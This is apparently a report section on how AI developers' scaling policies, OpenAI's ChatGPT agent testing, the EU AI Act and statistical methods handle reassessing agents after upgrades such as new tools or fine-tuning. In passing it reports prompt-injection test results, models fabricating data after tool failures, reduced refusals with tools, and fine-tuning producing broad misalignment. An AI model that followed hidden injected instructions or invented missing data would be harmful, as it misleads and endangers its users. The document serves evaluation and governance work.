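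Calendar time is a crude measure, though. Davidson and colleagues estimated that some techniques applied after training improved performance as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would. Anthropic aimed to finish a new assessment within about a month of a fourfold gain from training, but a tenfold gain from a scaffold could have gone unassessed for much longer unless the officer intervened.

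### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect in July. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes one within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

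The new version has advantages. It requires Anthropic to review every released model at least twice a year, even if nobody has noticed a change in it. The reports cover safeguards and behaviour as well as capabilities. Anthropic must also track and report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it has described.

The 2026 policy also covers how people use a model. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. A model could cross that threshold without any change to its weights if a company gave it more access. This threshold is closer to the whole-system view than anything in the 2025 triggers.

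On the other hand, the numerical triggers are gone. An outsider could at least ask whether six months had passed, but Anthropic itself judges whether a model is "significantly more capable". The new triggers also don't mention scaffolding. The rule for extra analysis applies when the company deploys a *model*, so the wording suggests that if Anthropic gave an old model a powerful new tool, the change could wait for the next scheduled report. Each report has to include evaluations of every model it covers, but the policy doesn't specify which tools the model must have during them.

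The consequences of an assessment have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It can still choose to pause, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

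### A threshold that no single model has crossed

In both versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The 2026 policy also requires the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already creating the risk.

Some decisions depend on exactly what crossed a threshold. One such threshold is met when AI speeds up AI research enough that capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate. In a financial filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements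 can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the document is about a single model.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether the rule applies if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

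### OpenAI's rules for deployments

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to deployments. A new or updated deployment needs an assessment if it has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents that only its own staff use
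- any significant change in the conditions under which an existing model runs, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the change means that the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- small updates, or smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

OpenAI's rules cover tools and scaffolds much more clearly than Anthropic's. They also fit the reasons for thinking a system safe. For example, OpenAI allows a safeguards report to argue that a model can't cause a certain harm because restricted permissions or missing output channels leave it no way to act. A new tool could invalidate that argument even if the model's capabilities and inclinations stayed the same. The old report would then no longer apply, and OpenAI would have to reassess.

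The weakness is that OpenAI has to know quite a lot about a change before it can tell whether the change needs an assessment. An update needs one if it is unexpectedly capable, but OpenAI can only discover that by testing it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, decides unclear cases. It also recommends what to do after an assessment, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

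Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, the company decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It can decide against an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. For models subject to the EU's rules, OpenAI also updates the report when it has reason to think that the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. Its examples include further training, a serious incident, and new uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially raise the risk.

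One particularly useful requirement is that OpenAI record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. If the invoice company did the same, its first test report might include the sentence "These results assume that the assistant cannot make payments." Whoever installed the payment tool would know which conclusions to recheck.

| Rules | What the company assesses | What leads to a new assessment | Who decides |
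|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | A model, including what attackers could do with it using scaffolds | A fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All released models and some internal ones, with their safeguards | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | The same two people, sometimes with the board and the trust |
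| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A deployment of a model or agent | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A model, including its use in OpenAI's own systems | A material change in the grounds for accepting its risks, with a check every six months | OpenAI, advised by the same group |

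In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would then have to examine a model while it was still changing, long before it had a product name.

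### The case of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined several existing tools. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it could do multi-step research, like the company's earlier deep research product, and operate websites through a visual browser, like OpenAI's earlier agent Operator. It also had a terminal for running code and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive.

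OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as a new model in the same family as o3 and trained it for its new role, for example to ask for confirmation before buying something. Because the weights and the tools changed together, this case can't show what effect the tools alone would have had.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry at launch, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but its previous models had been close to that level and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but together be enough to reach the High level. If it had only compared each version with the one before, it could have missed this, just as a developer could miss a series of small edits that turned an invoice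 checker into a share trader.

Some of the evidence came from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests for biological risks. It found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison probably overstates the newer system's advantage. Still, the improvement came on tasks where one would expect better research tools to help.

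ChatGPT agent also appeared to change while SecureBio was testing it. During two sets of questions, it stopped running long series of searches and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. SecureBio attributed this to an apparent change in how the agent worked, so the results in one assessment may come from two configurations with the same name.

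### What OpenAI tested again

OpenAI repeated its standard tests for forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), false statements, bias and conflicting instructions. It also tested for risks from the tools, especially prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the agent reads. The table compares ChatGPT agent with the GPT-4o and o3 versions of Operator. Higher figures are better.

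| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, GPT-4o | Operator, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Asking the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

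ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of the five tests, including the one closest to the invoice assistant's new job. A newer agent from the same family is therefore not necessarily as careful with money as the older one. OpenAI notes that the prompt injection figures describe the model alone, without the monitors and filters around it. In a separate test, ChatGPT agent always asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction.

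OpenAI's published figures for o3's factual accuracy came from tests without browsing, so it tested o3 with browsing to compare it with ChatGPT agent. It had also built a harder set of hacking challenges, so it ran the older models again on those. For these challenges it focused on results without browsing, to prevent the models from looking up published solutions. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below the High level. Testing without browsing is a reasonable way to measure a model's own skill, but the product that customers received could browse.

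OpenAI also launched the agent with some abilities disabled or restricted. It turned off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not use prompt injection to extract data from it, and it limited the terminal's internet access. In sensitive places such as a bank's website, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these limits. Lifting one would itself be an upgrade, and under the framework the Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether the existing safeguards report still applied.

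### Testing with room to spare

A developer can also try to account for later upgrades before they happen. It tests a model with the best scaffolds available and requires the result to be well below the danger level, so that the model would still be below that level after moderate upgrades.

Anthropic's original policy had a margin of this kind. If E is the model's effective compute and E_d the level at which a model would become dangerous, a sixfold buffer requires

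6E < E_d

If new scaffolds and fine-tuning later multiply the model's effective compute by g, the old conclusion still holds as long as g is no more than 6. But gains can combine. If fine-tuning multiplies effective compute by 2 and a new scaffold multiplies it by 4, and neither interferes with the other, then g = 8 and the model may be past the threshold, even though neither change alone would have used up the buffer.

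Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to show how large the buffer should be. Its 2025 policy still included some margin, for instance in case someone stole a model or altered it with Anthropic's own fine-tuning service in the months after testing. Anthropic acknowledged that such effects were very hard to estimate. OpenAI doesn't set a number either. It treats every test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and it may assume that a model has crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

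The margin a developer needs depends largely on how good the original test was. In the office tests described earlier, a few pages of instructions took some agents from almost no success to completing more than half of the tasks, and few margins would cover a gain that large. But METR found that commercial coding agents added little to its own simple scaffolds. So a developer that tests with good scaffolds from the start can expect smaller gains from later upgrades. OpenAI's framework requires testing with the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI also promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its tests as needed, which is necessary because scaffolds may improve a lot within a year.

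Some thresholds already take tools into account. OpenAI defines the Critical level in cybersecurity partly by what a "tool-augmented model" could do to well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached this level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". Because the rating covers what the model could do with tools, it doesn't become out of date when somebody supplies them.

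A margin helps much less with propensities than with capabilities. A tester can usually assume that better equipment makes a model more capable, and so leaves room for it to do better than it did in the test. Testers can't assume that sycophancy or caution will change in a particular direction. In Gringras's experiments, the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less so. Because no scaffold brings out the most bad behavior in every model, a developer can't test the worst case once and assume that every later configuration will behave better.

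### Who checks the developers

Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during its policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, even though the policy arguably required an update. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

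Anthropic considers that all four posed minimal risk, which is surely true of the delay. The missing techniques matter more for an agent that people will upgrade, because a weak test makes a model look further from dangerous capabilities than it is, and the next scaffold may supply what the testers left out. Anthropic responded to the delay partly by extending the interval between assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. The change may have improved the assessments, but it also left more time for unexamined changes.

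Outside reviewers have begun to look at the substance of the developers' reports. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Anthropic also commits to having a third party check roughly once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that check does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial, also begun in November, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment from inside the company.

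### Upgrades that the developer never sees

All of these rules apply to changes that the developer makes or knows about. But the invoice company rents its model from a developer, writes its own scaffold and connects its own payment service. Its upgrade involves no new model or feature from the developer, so it triggers none of the developer's rules. OpenAI's governance framework mentions integrations into OpenAI's systems but not integrations into a customer's.

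The developer may learn something about the change, since the payment tool's description is in the model's prompt. But the developer still doesn't know whether the tool moves real money, how much it can send, or whether a clerk has to approve each payment. OpenAI could scan every tool call in ChatGPT agent and require confirmations because it ran the whole product. When a customer owns the scaffold, those protections are largely up to them.

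Developers' policies partly address this by having them assess a model when they open it to changes. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning as a significant change, so it may reassess a model before customers can train it. That doesn't ensure that anyone assesses the thousands of versions customers then produce. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how the protections for its riskier models would hold up on a partner's platform. Those protections were against deliberate misuse, so they would not have detected whether a well-meaning company's assistant had become careless with payments.

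Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it no longer sees the changes that would prompt it to assess the model again. OpenAI's framework calls for testing such a model with fine-tuning before release, because afterwards anyone can retrain it or connect it to any tool. That single assessment has to cover every later upgrade, and if its safety margin proves too small, the developer can't withdraw the copies already downloaded.

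Anthropic's pause in November 2026 has a similar limit. It holds back new models, but it doesn't stop a customer from giving a released Claude model a longer memory, a team of sub-agents and access to a bank account. The customer may be the only one who knows about this configuration, and so the only one who could test it.

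## What the law treats as a new or modified system

The law might cover the invoice company's upgrades, though none of the developers' own rules do. Legislators have to decide who must reassess a changed system, even if philosophers can leave open whether it is a new one. The European Union's AI Act has one rule for changes to AI systems and another for changes to the models inside them.

### Substantial modification

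The rule for systems applies only to those the Act classes as high-risk. Some are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of regulated products. Others are intended for purposes the Act lists, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider (roughly, the company responsible for developing it) must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

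Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it does either of two things:

- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements.
- It changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk AI system that is substantially modified must undergo a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with its current user. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes the changed system as "a new AI system". The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture, which is broader than the article's wording. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

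Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only retrained the system on the last twelve months of applications, or only lowered the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets interviews without changing any code or weights.

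When the law treats a modified system as new, the new assessment can still use some of the old evidence. Schnurr explains that under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a company may keep earlier tests of anything the modification does not affect.

### Changes planned in advance

The definition exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. The Act makes the same exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the changes stay within what the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider that expects to retrain its system every month can say so in the first assessment and set limits on how much the system's performance may change.

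How much this exempts depends on how broadly the provider writes the plan. Small updates could also add up, like the edits that turned an invoice checker into a share trader. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial one.

A plan may also overlook other systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system to set alarm thresholds on the ward from those scores. The first vendor recalibrates the scores under a declared plan, making them more accurate. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and the update to the scores was exempt.

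The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A 2022 change in the law lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Under the AI Act, by contrast, providers of most systems on the high-risk list assess their own systems, so often no outsider has to approve their planned changes.

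### What applies now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on models.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Since February 2025, with additions since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
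| The same duties for models already on the market by August 2025 | From 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for systems on the high-risk list | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The rule on substantial modification has little practical effect yet. High-risk systems already in use when the requirements start to apply will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

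### Ferrario's reading of the Act

Ferrario argues that these rules implicitly test whether a system remains the same over time. The conformity assessment records what a system is for and how well it must work, monitoring checks that it still meets those requirements, and a substantial modification ends the old system. This closely resembles his own criterion, which depends on a system's function and on how well it keeps its commitments. He acknowledges that the Act does not combine the requirements into a single level of trustworthiness. The Act also sets a condition for when a system becomes a new one, but does not fully explain what it takes to remain the same one.

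His example of a hospital triage system, which sorts emergency patients into high and low priority, shows how hard the rule could be to apply. After an outbreak of respiratory disease that mainly affects older patients, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking with patients' families.

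The Act also requires transparency and human oversight, so stable accuracy would not settle this dispute. If the engineers' changes were the substantial ones, the hospital could become the provider and have to arrange the new assessment itself.

The exemption for planned changes is a problem for Ferrario's reading. Suppose two hospitals have identical triage systems and make identical changes, but only one provider planned them. The Act would treat the system with the planned changes as the old one and the other as new, even though the two are still identical. It would be strange if a system's survival depended on whether its provider had documented the changes in advance. The exemption makes sense as a rule about evidence, however, because the provider has already assessed the planned change. "A new AI system" may therefore just mean "a system that needs a new assessment".

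Ferrario could reply that a planned change is part of a system's commitments from the start, and his own criterion makes the same exception. Legal identity can also depend on paperwork, as a company's does. These points are a fair defence of a legal test of identity, but they give little reason to think the Act's test is right about when an AI system really persists.

Ferrario also claims that the Act has no test for whether two systems are the same at a given time. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions in the same country. If a fault appears at one of them, the authorities have to decide whether the others need the same correction, even though the institutions' engineers may have made different changes. According to Ferrario, the Act largely leaves such questions to laws on particular products. The rules for medical devices, for example, let a manufacturer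 use clinical data from an "equivalent" device if the two are similar technically, biologically and clinically. A stand-alone system, such as one for recruitment, may not be covered by any such law.

The amendment adopted in July complicates this claim slightly. Under it, the exemption for older systems also covers later units of the "same type and model", as long as the design remains unchanged. Applying the exemption therefore requires judging whether two units are the same. But this test applies only to the exemption, and the recital doesn't explain what makes two systems the same type and model, so Ferrario's complaint still largely holds.

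### When a customer becomes a model's provider

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as starting with its first large training run and remaining the same model whatever its provider does to it afterwards. If another company modifies the model, that company may become the provider of a new one. Fine-tuning by a customer could therefore create a new model even if the same fine-tuning by the original provider would not. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, because the original provider must keep its documents up to date anyway, but it would be odd as a theory of identity.

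A customer becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The European Commission gives an indicative threshold, based on the computing power used for training:

C_modification > C_original ÷ 3

For many language models, the guidelines estimate this as C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If a company trains the whole model further, P is the same on both sides and cancels out:

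D_modification > D_original ÷ 3

The company would have to train the model on a third as much text as the developer originally used. Suppose the invoice company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on a million invoices of 500 tokens each:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations

A company that cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 16,000 times what the company used for fine-tuning. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 160 times what the company used.

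The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. In the experiments on insecure code described earlier, DeepSeek-V3.1 became broadly misaligned within 40 training steps. The threshold is only indicative, so a small modification with large effects could still make a customer the provider. But the Commission's FAQ mentions only the one-third figure, so a company that read only the FAQ would probably conclude that it had none of a provider's duties. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

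### Whether tools alone can trigger the rules

Adding tools cannot reach the one-third threshold, because the European Commission counts only computing that contributes to changing a model's weights, and a payment tool changes none. A powerful tool probably would not meet the broader test of a significant change either, though this is less certain. That test concerns modifications to the model, and a tool changes the system around it.

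New tools can trigger a duty to update a model's safety report under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must update the report when it has reason to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances can be such a reason, and access to additional tools is one of the Code's examples of how such a change may come about. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it should update the report before releasing the changed model. This duty falls on the model's developer, not its customers.

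Giving a high-risk system new tools can also count as a substantial modification. Schnurr lists external tools, agent scaffolding and revised instructions among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses similar language for models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial. Whether a new tool counts therefore depends largely on each developer's criteria.

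### Classifying the invoice assistant

The invoice company built its assistant for its own use, so it is probably the system's provider under the AI Act, even though it rents the model. The assistant is probably not high-risk, because checking and paying suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The table shows what would follow from each upgrade once the high-risk rules start to apply, both if the assistant is high-risk and if it is not.

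| Upgrade | If the assistant is not high-risk | If it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Payment tool | No new assessment | Probably a substantial modification, unless the company planned it |
| (b) Planning loop | No new assessment, unless its linked actions serve a listed purpose | Depends on whether it affects accuracy, human oversight or another requirement |
| (c) Persistent memory | No new assessment, unless the company uses the notes for a listed purpose | Perhaps exempt, if the first assessment set limits on what the assistant may learn |
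| (d) Fine-tuning | No new assessment, and far too little training to reach the one-third threshold | Exempt if planned, otherwise depends on its effects |

The classification could change without any upgrade. If managers started using the assistant's notes to judge which clerks work too slowly, the company would be using it to evaluate workers, which is a listed purpose. The same could happen if the company started using it to rate the creditworthiness of suppliers who are individuals.

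An agent is harder to classify if it drifts into such work without anyone deciding that it should. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. But Schnurr points out that the Act's rule on changes of purpose does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. An ordinary assistant also has no initial conformity assessment to compare the changed version against. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification.

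The date of the upgrade could also matter. If the assistant turned out to be high-risk, the company could add the payment tool before 2 December 2027 and keep the exemption for older systems. Adding it on or after that date could bring the whole assistant under the high-risk rules.

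## When an earlier test result can be reused

A company can rarely retest everything after a change, so it has to work out which earlier results still hold. If the invoice assistant has ten optional tools, the company can combine them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 runs, not counting any changes to the instructions or the model.

A tester who reuses an old result therefore needs a reason to think it still holds, such as one of these:

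- The change only took something away.
- The tested behaviour does not depend on the part that changed.
- The earlier test used a stronger configuration than the new one.
- A sample of results from the new configuration matches the old results within a stated margin.

All of these are sometimes good reasons, but none of them is always enough.

### Taking a tool away

An assistant that has lost its payment tool can't pay a forged invoice, so some safety findings clearly still hold after the tool is removed. Earlier results are harder to reuse for tasks that needed the tool. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool, and the agent should carry out one and decline or ask a question in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of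 pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. These figures show that agents often fail to stop when they should, but they don't isolate the effect of removing a tool, because missing tools are only one of the benchmark's eight kinds of problem.

Agents may also invent information they can't retrieve. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines cases in which an agent calls a tool correctly but gets nothing usable back. Models commonly gave an answer anyway, sometimes by treating missing data as zero. Whether they did so depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as a failure. If the company revokes the assistant's access to the order database but leaves the tool's description in the prompt, the assistant might report that an invoice matches an order it never saw.

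### A part that seems irrelevant

Reading a scanned total probably doesn't depend on the payment tool, but it is easy to be wrong about which behaviours a change will affect. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests less often when they had tools for examining images, even though such tools seem unrelated to refusal. This happened on all three of the safety benchmarks it used. The paper attributes the drop partly to the harmful request becoming less prominent as tool results pile up, and partly to the model concentrating on reporting what it has found. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

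Tools can also interact in ways that tests with one or two tools would miss. Suppose a forged email asks the assistant to update a supplier's bank details. The company loses money only if the assistant can read the email, edit the supplier's record and make the payment. Testing each of the company's ten tools alone and in every pair would take only 10 + 45 = 55 configurations, but none of them would include all three tools.

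### A stronger configuration in the earlier test

If an agent failed at a dangerous task with the best tools and plenty of time, it will probably fail with worse tools and less time. Developers may similarly accept a new model because it is broadly less capable than one they have already judged safe, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on older tests.

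Testers also can't easily be sure that the earlier configuration was the stronger one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more text to work with than tests usually allow. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. An agent with a higher token limit than its testers set may therefore be more capable than the one they tested.

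In some of the runs, the researchers' software told the model whether each answer was correct, which real users can't usually do. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. The benefit also varied by task, and nearly doubling the budget on one software benchmark added only 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an earlier international exercise in which one model regularly used up its budget but gained almost nothing when given a larger one. A tester therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for one model is large enough for its successor.

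This reason, like a safety margin, works much better for capabilities than for propensities. Liu and colleagues found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so an agent that behaved well with excellent tools may behave worse with poor ones.

### Failing to find a difference

The remaining option is to test a sample. Suppose the company runs the old and new assistants 300 times each and finds no statistically significant difference in their error rates. This doesn't show that they are equally reliable, because a small test can miss a large difference.

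Even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt. If the new assistant sent 1% of payments to the wrong account, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 runs would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Three hundred runs without an error rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A company that makes 1,000 payments a month could still average almost ten errors a month.

Comparing two low rates takes many more runs. To tell an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, the company needs roughly

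n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

runs of each configuration. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 300 runs of each, the test would detect this doubling of the error rate less than one time in five.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". A new version passes only if the test shows no significant decline and had enough statistical power to detect one.

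### Showing that two versions are close enough

Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. The tester first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least m until the data show otherwise. One test has to rule out that the new version is worse by m or more, and another has to rule out that it is better by m or more.

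Giving both versions the same invoices makes this cheaper, because the sample size then depends on d, the share of invoices that exactly one version gets right:

n ≈ (1.64 + 1.28)² × d ÷ m²

If d is 12% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the company needs about 2,600 invoices for 80% power, assuming the versions are in fact equally accurate. Halving the margin quadruples the number of invoices needed.

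*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a sample size of 1,855 for the same case, using 0.84 instead of 1.28. With that sample, two equally accurate versions would pass only about 60% of the time, because chance can push the result past either end of the margin. But a company that only wants to rule out a decline needs just one of the two tests, so 1,855 is the right number for that purpose.

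Singh studied models that developers had compressed to run more cheaply. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none had stated in advance a numerical margin for how much worse it could be. A suitable margin depends on the task. Two points may be reasonable for reading invoices, but if the assistant misdirects 1% of payments, a 2-point margin would allow that rate to rise to almost 3%.

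Matching averages can also hide changes that cancel out, as they did for individual models in Gringras's experiments. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. But the second version got 9.1% of the problems wrong that the first got right, and got 8.5% right that the first got wrong. The invoice assistant's average could likewise stay the same while its mistakes became more expensive, if the new ones were all on its largest payments.

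Testers also have to score both versions in the same way. In another of Singh's experiments, changing only the software that extracted a model's answers raised its score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was identical.

### When an upgrade multiplies the actions

A result can carry over perfectly and still support the wrong decision. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes wrong, and the assistant takes five actions per invoice. The planning loop raises this to 100 actions without making any single action riskier. If errors are independent, the share of invoices with at least one error is

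1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% before the upgrade, and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% after it

At 1,000 invoices a month, the number of faulty invoices rises from about five to about 95. The company may have reused the error rate correctly, but it also needed to reconsider whether that rate was still acceptable. If errors cluster in the same invoices, fewer invoices would be faulty, and a planning loop that checks its own work might catch some of the errors.

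### The same tasks in two test environments

A result may depend on the software that testers built around the agent, even when nobody has upgraded the agent itself. In 2026, the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes investigated this by agreeing on 12 office tasks and building separate environments to run them in (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another firm without revealing that its own company was considering suing that firm.

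Both institutes tested the same three models, ran each task ten times per model, and used the same fourth model to play the user and score the results. The institutes used different scaffolds and tool servers. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for correctness and safety.

| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
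| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs look similar, but each figure comes from at most 60 runs. For example, Model C's results on Singapore's tasks are compatible with a true difference of more than 10 points in either direction. Model B's 23-point gap is harder to explain by chance.

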